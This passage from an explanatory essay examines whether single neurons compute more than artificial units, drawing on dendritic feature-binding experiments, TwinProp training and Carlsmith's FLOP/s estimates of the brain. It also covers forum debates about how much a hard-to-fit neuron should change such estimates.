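so the four amounts together must exceed 2θ. To stay silent for the wrong pairs, it needs

g + s ≤ θ and o + t ≤ θ,

so the same four amounts can come to at most 2θ. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, tested a detailed model of a neuron from a mouse's visual cortex on this problem. They placed 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses at random over its dendrites, and each feature activated a random selection of them. After each spike, their learning rule changes a synapse's strength based on when the synapse was last active and the voltage around it, both of which could be available to a real synapse. The rule also needs a signal from outside the cell that indicates whether the response was right.

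The full cell and two simpler versions of it were trained separately. In the passive version, the NMDA receptors no longer responded to voltage. In the point neuron, all the synapses sat on the cell body. A harder task had 49 pairs of features, and each pair had a random label. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Version of the cell | 4 pairs, steady input | 49 pairs, steady input | 49 pairs, timed bursts |
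|---|---|---|---|
| Full cell | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Passive dendrites | 78% | 72% | 91% |
| Point neuron | 53% | 62% | 89% |

With steady input and four pairs, the versions with branches did far better than the point neuron, which scored 53%. A point neuron could get three of the four pairs right by firing only for the green triangle, which would give it 75% without noise. Its lower score therefore partly reflects the training, and the gap somewhat overstates what the branches add.

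In the 2021 experiment, removing the NMDA currents from a layer 5 cell made it much easier to predict. The passive version of Bicknell and Häusser's cell, whose NMDA receptors were insensitive to voltage, scored only three percentage points below the full version. If difficulty of prediction measured ability, the gap should have been large. This comparison is only suggestive, because Bicknell and Häusser used a different cell and did not measure how hard each version was to predict. The full cell also coped better with noise. When they arranged the synapses to rule out the usual solution, it learned another one, while the passive cell failed to learn the task.

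In the last column, each active synapse received its input in a burst of about 50 milliseconds, at a time that depended on the feature. With this input, the point neuron did almost as well as the full cell. The proof above does not rule this out, because it assumes that all contributions arrive together. If green and triangle take effect early and orange and square take effect late, the effects of green and square never add up at the same moment. A point neuron can therefore separate these pairs when the encoding puts the necessary information into the timing of the inputs.

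### Living cells

In *Demonstration that sublinear dendrites enable linearly non-separable computations*, Cazé, Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues (2024) tested feature binding in living neurons, using slices of brain tissue. They chose stellate cells, small neurons from the cerebellum with thin, passive dendrites. When several synapses on one branch are active, the local voltage rises, and each synapse then lets in less current. Inputs on the same branch therefore have a combined effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects, while the effects of inputs on different branches add up almost fully.

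This is enough to bind features. If the inputs for green and circle arrive on one branch, and those for yellow and triangle on another, a green triangle or a yellow circle activates both branches and can make the cell fire. A green circle or a yellow triangle activates only one branch, and the combined effect of the two inputs can fall short of the threshold. Cazé and his colleagues used a laser to release glutamate, the chemical that excites these synapses, at chosen spots on the dendrites, and assigned a feature to each spot.

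Only four cells went through the full test, because the experiment is demanding. Two of them gave the right response to all the relevant pairs in about half the trials. A point neuron whose voltage fluctuates at random could also succeed by luck, but in at most one trial in 16 if the fluctuations are independent and follow a bell curve.

A simulation suggested that they often failed because small changes in resting voltage cause errors. The simulated cell responded correctly at −68 millivolts, but at −64 it also fired for a wrong pair, and at −72 it did not fire for a right one. Random fluctuations made failures more common.

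The stellate cells had not learned anything, since the researchers decided which spot stood for which feature. They are also not cortical cells, and *Glutamate spillover drives robust all-or-none dendritic plateau potentials* points out that nobody knows whether single neurons solve this problem in a living animal. Scientific American reports that a July 2026 study in *Science* gave the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites can compute independently of the cell body. That makes it more plausible that animals use such abilities, but it does not show that a neuron performs a given task.

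### Training a neuron through its twin

In June 2026 Aizenbud and colleagues, from the same group as Beniaguev, posted a much more ambitious test, *What can a neuron compute*. They tested which tasks a detailed model of a rat's layer 5 cell can perform with the strengths and positions of its synapses chosen as well as possible.

Finding good choices is difficult because a neuron's output is all-or-none. A slight change to one synapse usually leaves the spikes unchanged, so trying small changes gives little indication of which ones would help. The digital twin instead gives a probability of a spike at each millisecond. This probability changes smoothly, and backpropagation can calculate how every input affects it. The preprint's method, TwinProp, therefore trains the neuron through its twin. Beniaguev described an early version in his 2023 thesis.

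It has four steps. The researchers train a deep network to reproduce the detailed neuron's responses, and then freeze its weights. In front of the network they put an adjustable table, W, that specifies how strongly each incoming axon acts at each place on the dendrites. They convert the examples of a task into spikes, run these through W and the frozen twin, and adjust W to reduce

Σ (y − f(Wa))²,

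where a is the incoming spikes, y is the output they want, f is the twin, and the sum covers all the examples. Finally, they copy W into the detailed model and check whether it performs the task as well.

The last step matters because settings that work in the twin can fail in the detailed model. In his thesis, Beniaguev tried to teach the layer 5 cell XOR. Three hundred axons carried two inputs, whose values changed at random every 50 milliseconds, and a third that stayed constant. The twin learned the task well, but when he copied its settings to the detailed model, that model also fired when it should have been silent. He then penalised settings that raised the voltage at those times. This reduced the false spikes without eliminating them, and he counted the second attempt as a failure too.

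Beniaguev compared the problem to adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to exploit a network's errors. Training W pushes the twin towards inputs unlike those it learned from, where it may no longer match the neuron. Beniaguev suggested adding such inputs to the twin's training data or building a more accurate twin. Wright and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with the digital model of their laser device.

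According to *What can a neuron compute*, the detailed model can now classify natural images and sounds with high accuracy, and does so significantly better than a perceptron or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solves XOR, the parity of ten bits, and random Boolean tasks, in which the right answer to each combination of inputs is arbitrary. Harder tasks engaged non-linear mechanisms, including NMDA receptors, in more of the dendritic tree. Removing these mechanisms or collapsing the tree made performance markedly worse.

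This last result differs from Bicknell and Häusser's, in which the passive cell did nearly as well as the full one. Both results can be right, since their task was much simpler than classifying images. But the comparison is fair only if the altered cell gets its own training, as Bicknell and Häusser's did. Otherwise, the cell may fail only because its synapses were set up to work with the mechanism it lost.

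### What parity and random tables require

The parity of ten bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit changes the answer, which makes parity very hard to compute with a weighted sum. A point neuron that fires when five or more bits are 1 is right for 638 of the 1,024 possible inputs, or 62%, and no other choice of weights and threshold does better. A neuron that solves the task can therefore compute something far beyond what a point neuron can.

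But a small network can also solve the task. It has ten hidden units, the first of which fires if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. An output unit adds up their responses with weights +1, −1, +1 and so on, so the total is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. This network has 11 units, whereas the network that first predicted the layer 5 cell well had 896. If the bits arrive one after another, the lamp with a push-button can solve the task too.

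Random Boolean tasks are a more informative test of the range of functions a neuron can compute, because they show whether the same cell can solve many arbitrary tasks after a change to its synapses. Success on these tasks is the strongest reason for Aizenbud and colleagues to call such cells "general-purpose analog computational units".

The class still has limits. A random task with ten binary inputs has 1,024 answers, which a cell with thousands of synapses might be able to store. With 20 inputs there are more than a million answers, so a cell with 10,000 synapses would have to store about 100 bits in each synapse, and no synapse is that precise. Being general-purpose in this sense is therefore quite different from being able to run any program.

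### From pictures to spikes

Researchers have to convert a picture into spikes before they can present it to a neuron, and that conversion can perform part of the task. Beniaguev noted that a neuron's performance on the same task may depend on how the spikes represent the input. In an extreme case, a trained vision network could recognise the animal in a photograph and send spikes down one axon for a cat and another for a dog, and any point neuron could then tell the two apart.

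Jones and Kording gave their tree-shaped networks the raw pixels of small photographs of cats and dogs. A single tree got 56% right and 32 joined trees got 58%, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary two-layer network of the same size did no better, at 56% to 57%. The task is hard without earlier processing of the pictures, so if a single neuron did very well on it, much of its success would probably come from that processing.

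If the perceptron and the integrate-and-fire neuron receive the same spikes as the detailed cell, any advantage the cell has over them comes from the cell and not from its input. The cell's margin over these simple baselines is therefore a better measure of its ability than its accuracy alone.

### Could a real neuron find these settings?

Backpropagation through a twin shows that suitable settings exist, but a living neuron has no twin and isn't given the correct answers, so it would have to reach similar settings through changes at its own synapses. Bicknell and Häusser's rule shows that this is possible for feature binding if something outside the cell supplies feedback. *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* (Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rule based on local calcium and a reward signal can also solve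 feature binding in a model of neurons from the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Recognising natural images is much harder than binding two features.

The neuron in *What can a neuron compute* is also a model, and it may be able to do things that a living cell cannot. The stellate cells are evidence that living neurons can compute things that point neurons cannot, but their task was far simpler than the modeled neuron's, and they did it only about half the time.

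### Does the neuron match the network?

A neuron that outperforms a perceptron may still be less capable than a deep network, and TwinProp gives a reason to expect this. For every choice of synapses, the frozen twin with the table W in front of it reproduces the neuron, at least where the fit is accurate. Training all the twin's layers could only expand what it can compute, so a freely trained network of the same design should do at least about as well as the neuron on any task.

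Premise 3 requires the neuron to do as well as the network. To test this, one would train the whole network on the same spikes and compare its performance with the neuron's. The preprint's abstract gives a perceptron and an integrate-and-fire neuron as baselines, which show how far the neuron outperforms simple models but not how close it comes to a deep network. It is also unclear which network the neuron would have to match, since a much smaller network than the seven-layer one predicts the same simulated neuron just as well.

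The tests so far therefore support part of what Beniaguev, Segev and London suspected in 2020. Detailed models of cortical neurons can do several things that a point neuron cannot, and there is evidence that living cells of another kind can do one of them. None of this shows that a neuron can do everything a seven-layer network can.

### Scores and abilities

These tests are better evidence of what a neuron can do than the difficulty of predicting it, because they do not rely on any of the three premises. The relay with random delays gets a high complexity score, but a test would show that it can't bind colours to shapes. Conversely, the stellate cells solved a problem that no point neuron with steady input can solve, although their passive dendrites lack the voltage-dependent mechanisms that made the layer 5 cell so hard to predict.

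A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the training may have caused the failure. In 2023 Beniaguev could not get the detailed layer 5 cell to compute XOR reliably, but three years later his colleagues reported that such a cell could do it.

Researchers could also use TwinProp to check whether human neurons, which are harder to predict than rat neurons, can do more. They could train detailed models of both on the same tasks, with the same input spikes, and compare the models' accuracy.

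## From neuron models to estimates of the brain's computing power

One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to work out how much computation it takes to model one neuron or synapse and multiply by the number of them, so any error in the first figure carries over to the estimate for the whole brain. Matching the brain would take about 5,000 copies of Fugaku, a leading supercomputer of 2020, if every neuron needs its own seven-layer network, but perhaps only ten graphics processors if much simpler models are enough.

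### How Carlsmith reached his range

Carlsmith started with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumed that each receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average, mainly because the brain lacks the energy for many more spikes. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second. The simplest model uses one FLOP per arrival, to add the synapse's weight to the cell's voltage. He allowed up to 100 FLOPs per arrival to cover complications such as the gradual opening and closing of channels, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

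He also had to estimate the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to update each neuron much more often. Depending on the neuron model, this also takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He guessed that learning would fall within the same range and that other signals in the brain would add little.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. In 2020, a graphics processor capable of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost around $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer, capable of about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, cost around $1 billion.

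### One cell at very different prices

The seven-layer network has 1,278 inputs and 128 channels in each layer. Carlsmith took each channel to combine 35 milliseconds of signals from the layer below, so the network needs this many multiplications per millisecond:

First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

He rounded the total up to 10 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network needs 20 million FLOPs per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Beniaguev told him that the figure for one cell looked about right.

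The network that Spieler and colleagues later fitted to the same data had only 5,329 parameters. If it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, it needs 10,658 FLOPs for these operations. Updating the fading traces of 1,278 inputs takes about 2,556 more, and computing the non-linear functions takes a few hundred. The total is roughly 14,000 FLOPs per millisecond, or 1.4 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. The same count for their version with 53,000 parameters, which did not rely on the order of the inputs, gives about 1.1 × 10⁸ FLOP/s.

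The table compares these figures with Carlsmith's for other models. The Izhikevich model uses two equations to reproduce many patterns of firing. The Hodgkin-Huxley model simulates the currents through a cell's ion channels, but the version Carlsmith used leaves out the cell's shape.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold function, every 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
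| Izhikevich model | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Network with 5,329 parameters | 14 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Network with 53,000 parameters | 110 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Seven-layer network | 20 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed neuron model | about 10 trillion | about 10²⁴ |

The last row is a very loose estimate. The last four rows describe the same cell, and the three networks predict its spikes about equally well, even though the most computationally demanding network uses over 1,000 times as much computation as the least demanding. Most of the 2 × 10²¹ therefore came from the design of the network. Each figure is an amount of computation that would be enough, so the lowest one replaces the others.

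Even the lowest figure for this cell is about ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, but it was calculated as if every neuron needed as much computation as a large pyramidal cell. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with relatively few synapses. If only the other 17 billion needed the small network, the total would be about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. That could be too low, because many cortical cells have several times as many synapses as the simulated cell had inputs, and the network doesn't learn. The revised figure is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, but it no longer gives us reason to think that Carlsmith's range is thousands of times too low.

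### What the brain's energy allows

These figures are the amounts of computing a digital machine needs to imitate neurons. Premise 2 of the inference is the stronger claim that the neuron itself performs the network's operations. For the seven-layer network, this is hard to believe on physical grounds.

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If it performed 2 × 10²¹ operations per second and each one erased four bits, it would exceed this limit. Ordinary digital hardware erases many more than four bits per FLOP. Carlsmith also cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum, which would leave the brain far below the limit.

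The argument isn't conclusive, because a physical process can in principle compute without erasing information at each step. It also doesn't limit how many operations a simulation needs, since a digital computer may need many to imitate something a cell does in one. But that is a reason to reject premise 2, because the number of operations then depends on the machine running the simulation.

### Imitation in the other direction

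In a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post, Michael St Jules suggested that people might be underestimating animal brains by a factor of up to 1,000. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objected that nobody had measured how many biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial one. Two kinds of unit can each be bad at imitating the other simply because each is best at what it does.

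For example, a threshold unit might output 1 when at least five of its ten inputs are 1, while a parity unit outputs 1 when an odd number of them are. The network described earlier uses 11 threshold units to compute the parity of ten bits. No network of parity units can imitate the threshold unit, because the network's output depends only on whether some fixed set of the original inputs contains an odd number of 1s, and that does not determine whether at least five inputs are 1. The first result alone would suggest that a parity unit is worth 11 threshold units, although by the same test one threshold unit is worth more than any number of parity units.

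Something similar may be true of neurons. An artificial unit can output a number such as 0.73 in a single step, whereas a neuron either fires or stays silent. A group of neurons could represent the number by the share of them that fire. If N neurons each fire independently with a probability of 0.73, the share typically misses by

√(0.73 × 0.27 / N) ≈ 0.44/√N.

Getting within 0.01 therefore takes about 2,000 neurons. This shows how a test in the other direction could produce a factor as large as the original 1,000. It doesn't show that an artificial unit is equivalent to 2,000 neurons, because real neurons may have more efficient codes and artificial networks often work with less precise numbers. Irving thought that taking the other direction into account could easily cut the original factor tenfold.

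### Predicting many neurons together

Irving also objected that the cost per neuron might fall when a network imitates many neurons at once. Suppose a group of neurons all respond to the same 1,000 complicated features of their input, and each neuron fires when a weighted sum of those features passes a threshold. Imitating one of them takes 1,000 units for the features and one for the neuron. Imitating N of them takes 1,000 + N, because the same features serve them all. The number of artificial units per neuron is therefore

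(1,000 + N)/N = 1 + 1,000/N.

The average computation per neuron is 1,001 units for a single neuron, 2 for a thousand neurons and 1.001 for a million. Multiplying the single-neuron figure by a million would therefore overstate the total for a million neurons about a thousandfold.

A network for the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye, behaves much like this. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict the spikes of salamander retinal cells from natural images. Its predictions had a correlation of over 0.7 with the cells' responses, where the cells' own consistency from one showing to the next was 0.8. Most of the computing goes into processing the image, and an extra cell adds only to the last layer. Carlsmith gives these costs, based on a conversation with Stephen Baccus, one of the researchers:

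| Cells predicted together | Total FLOP/s | FLOP/s per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| 676 | 20.4 billion | 30 million |
| 2,500 | 22.4 billion | 9 million |

The last two rows are projections, since a typical experiment covers only 5 to 15 cells. They assume that the features learned from a few cells would also work for the rest. If the projections are right, going from 676 cells to 2,500 adds only about 1.1 million FLOP/s per extra cell, less than a ten-thousandth of what the first cell requires.

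It is less clear how much computation a shared network would save for cortical neurons. The retinal cells all respond to one image, while each cortical neuron receives its own selection of spikes. Two cortical cells of the same type could share a network's weights, which would save memory, but the network would still have to process each cell's inputs separately. Any savings in computation would have to come from overlap between what different neurons compute.

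There is some evidence of such overlap. Carlsmith cites Wärnberg and Kumar, who wrote in a 2017 paper that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. The neurobiologist Markus Meister told Open Philanthropy that the brain probably uses many neurons to represent one variable because a single neuron is too unreliable. Digital computers don't have this problem, so a model might replace the whole group with a few numbers. Carlsmith wrote that this possibility would be at the top of his list of things to investigate further. But animals in such experiments usually do simple tasks, and their neural activity might vary along more dimensions during a more complex task.

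### What a transistor does

Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, thought that most of a neuron's extra complexity was probably not useful. He compared neurons to transistors, the electronic switches in a computer chip. Even an approximate description of a transistor takes three equations with 22 parameters, because the current through it depends on several voltages in a complicated way. But a digital chip uses it only as a switch that is on or off. A network trained to predict the transistor's exact current would therefore have to be far more complicated than a model of what the chip was calculating.

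Carlsmith shows how large the resulting error could be. Nvidia's V100 graphics processor has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock ticks per second. An investigator who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick, and would estimate its computing power at

2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The chip can do about 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high, even though it allows only one operation for each transistor. Programmers have also simulated the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. The original ran at about a million ticks per second. The simulation ran at about a thousand ticks per second on a computer that ran at about a billion, so each simulated tick took about a million of the computer's own ticks.

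Choosing the right level of description is hard even with complete data. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 processor, where they could record and alter anything. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the processor organises its work. Neuroscientists know much less about the brain, so they may be modelling details that don't matter or leaving out some that do. Carlsmith points out that an estimate at the wrong level can be too low as well as too high.

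### Details that evolution can use

The comparison with transistors has a weakness, because engineers work hard to make a transistor's details irrelevant. They keep its voltage clearly high or clearly low, so that small variations between transistors cannot change the result. This takes energy and space, but it lets them design a chip with billions of parts without considering the physics of each one. The philosopher Rosa Cao told Open Philanthropy something similar, that digital computers are fast and reliable because they are built to ignore much of what happens inside them.

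If a quirk of a membrane helps an animal survive, natural selection can preserve it, even if it makes the design harder to understand. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Open Philanthropy that evolution works by adding complexity rather than by simplifying. Using physical effects directly can also take much less hardware than digital arithmetic. Two electric currents add up when they meet in one wire, while a digital circuit needs a couple of hundred transistors to add two eight-digit binary numbers.

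Some neurons do depend on fine details. Certain neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to differences of less than ten microseconds between a sound's arrival times at the two ears, even though their spikes last about a millisecond. Spikes in dendrites may matter too. In 2017 Moore and colleagues reported that dendrites in living rats produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell bodies did, and suggested that the dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy that neural tissue uses. Energy is scarce in the brain, so if they are right, it would be surprising if those spikes did nothing useful.

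Byrnes acknowledged that this varies between animals. A microscopic worm has so few neurons that it probably has to use their every quirk, but he thought the cells behind human language and reasoning would need to perform simple, well-defined operations. He mentioned a model in which dendrites do little more than combine signals with AND and OR. Two experts made a related argument to Carlsmith, that the first neurons probably did something simple and that evolution seems more likely to have recombined such parts than to have built complex computation into each one.

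Even when a brain uses a detail of its neurons, a computer may be able to reproduce the result with little computation, as with the arithmetic in the locust's escape neuron. Evolution is a good reason to expect that a neuron's details matter more than a transistor's, but a model of the neuron may still not need to be nearly as large as the seven-layer network.

### A falling leaf

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked St Jules what it means for a biological neuron to be more computationally powerful than an artificial one. If it only means that simulating the neuron takes more computing, he wrote, then a falling leaf is more powerful than his laptop. Predicting exactly where the leaf will land would take an enormous calculation, but the leaf computes nothing useful. For most purposes, a simple distribution centred on the spot directly below the leaf could replace the calculation.

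St Jules replied that he meant a biological neuron might compute more complex functions of its inputs than an artificial neuron, or a wider variety of them, so a brain would need fewer neurons for a given task. In his words, biological neurons might have "more (useable) degrees of freedom for the same number of input connections". By this definition the leaf has no power, because nobody can adjust it to compute something else, but a neuron might have a lot, since changing its synapses changes how it responds.

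Kokotajlo accepted the definition but doubted that they could learn much about it from the experiment. He suggested that a unit that adds up its inputs and fires with a probability given by an S-shaped curve might work just as well in a brain-sized network that learns the same tasks. Such a unit wouldn't reproduce the neuron's exact spikes, just as the simple distribution doesn't reproduce the leaf's path. St Jules agreed that the experiment had not tested this directly. He still thought 1,000 was surprisingly large if biological neurons had no extra power, and suggested ten as a reasonable guess for the factor, though he admitted this was mostly intuition.

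Kokotajlo also argued that even if the factor of 1,000 were correct, one couldn't simply multiply existing forecasts by it. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, which drew on Carlsmith's work, used the brain as a rough guide to how large a capable AI system might have to be, with a wide margin for error. They did not assume that anyone would simulate a brain neuron by neuron, or that one artificial neuron could replace a biological one.

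### How much a hard fit should change an estimate

By the end of the exchange, St Jules and Kokotajlo agreed that the experiment was weak evidence that neurons have extra usable capacity. Kokotajlo thought so because he would have expected a neuron to be hard to simulate anyway, as most things in biology are. An easy fit would have been more informative, because it would have put an upper limit on what a neuron contributes. He thought it would have ruled out roughly the top half of Cotra's range for the required network size.

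Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows why. Call a neuron "rich" if it has much more usable capacity than a point neuron, and "plain" if it does not. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. They expect a rich neuron to be hard to fit 98% of the time. They also expect a plain one to be hard to fit 85% of the time, because cells contain so much detail that does nothing useful. These numbers are only illustrative. After a hard fit, the probability that the neuron is rich becomes

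(0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54.

After an easy fit, it would have become

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) ≈ 0.12.

The hard fit raises the probability that the neuron is rich by four percentage points, while an easy fit would have lowered it by 38. A hard fit was very likely whether the neuron was rich or plain, so observing one is only weak evidence that it is rich. An easy fit was unlikely in either case, but 7.5 times as likely for a plain neuron as for a rich one.

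Part of this imbalance follows from logic. If a small model matches a neuron on every input, the neuron cannot be rich. The 2% allows for the chance that the test missed the inputs on which a rich neuron would behave differently from the small model. But logic doesn't require a plain neuron to be easy to fit.

The result depends a lot on the figure of 85%. Someone who expected only half of plain neurons to be hard to fit should move from 50% to 66% after the hard fit, and someone who expected only a fifth to be hard should move to 83%. Beniaguev and his colleagues could argue for a lower figure because their method found a tiny network for an integrate-and-fire neuron. However, such a neuron is unusually easy for their kind of network to fit. Transistors and leaves suggest that useless complexity is common, though neither has evolved to process signals. Irving's missing test would help by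 showing how often one kind of unit is hard to imitate merely because it differs from another.

Direct tests such as TwinProp can change the estimate much more. Suppose a rich neuron has a 90% chance of clearly beating a point neuron on difficult tasks, and a plain one has a 10% chance. Success would raise the probability that the tested cell is rich from 54% to about 91%. It would not raise the FLOP/s needed to imitate the cell, however, if a network already reproduces the cell's spikes on those tasks.
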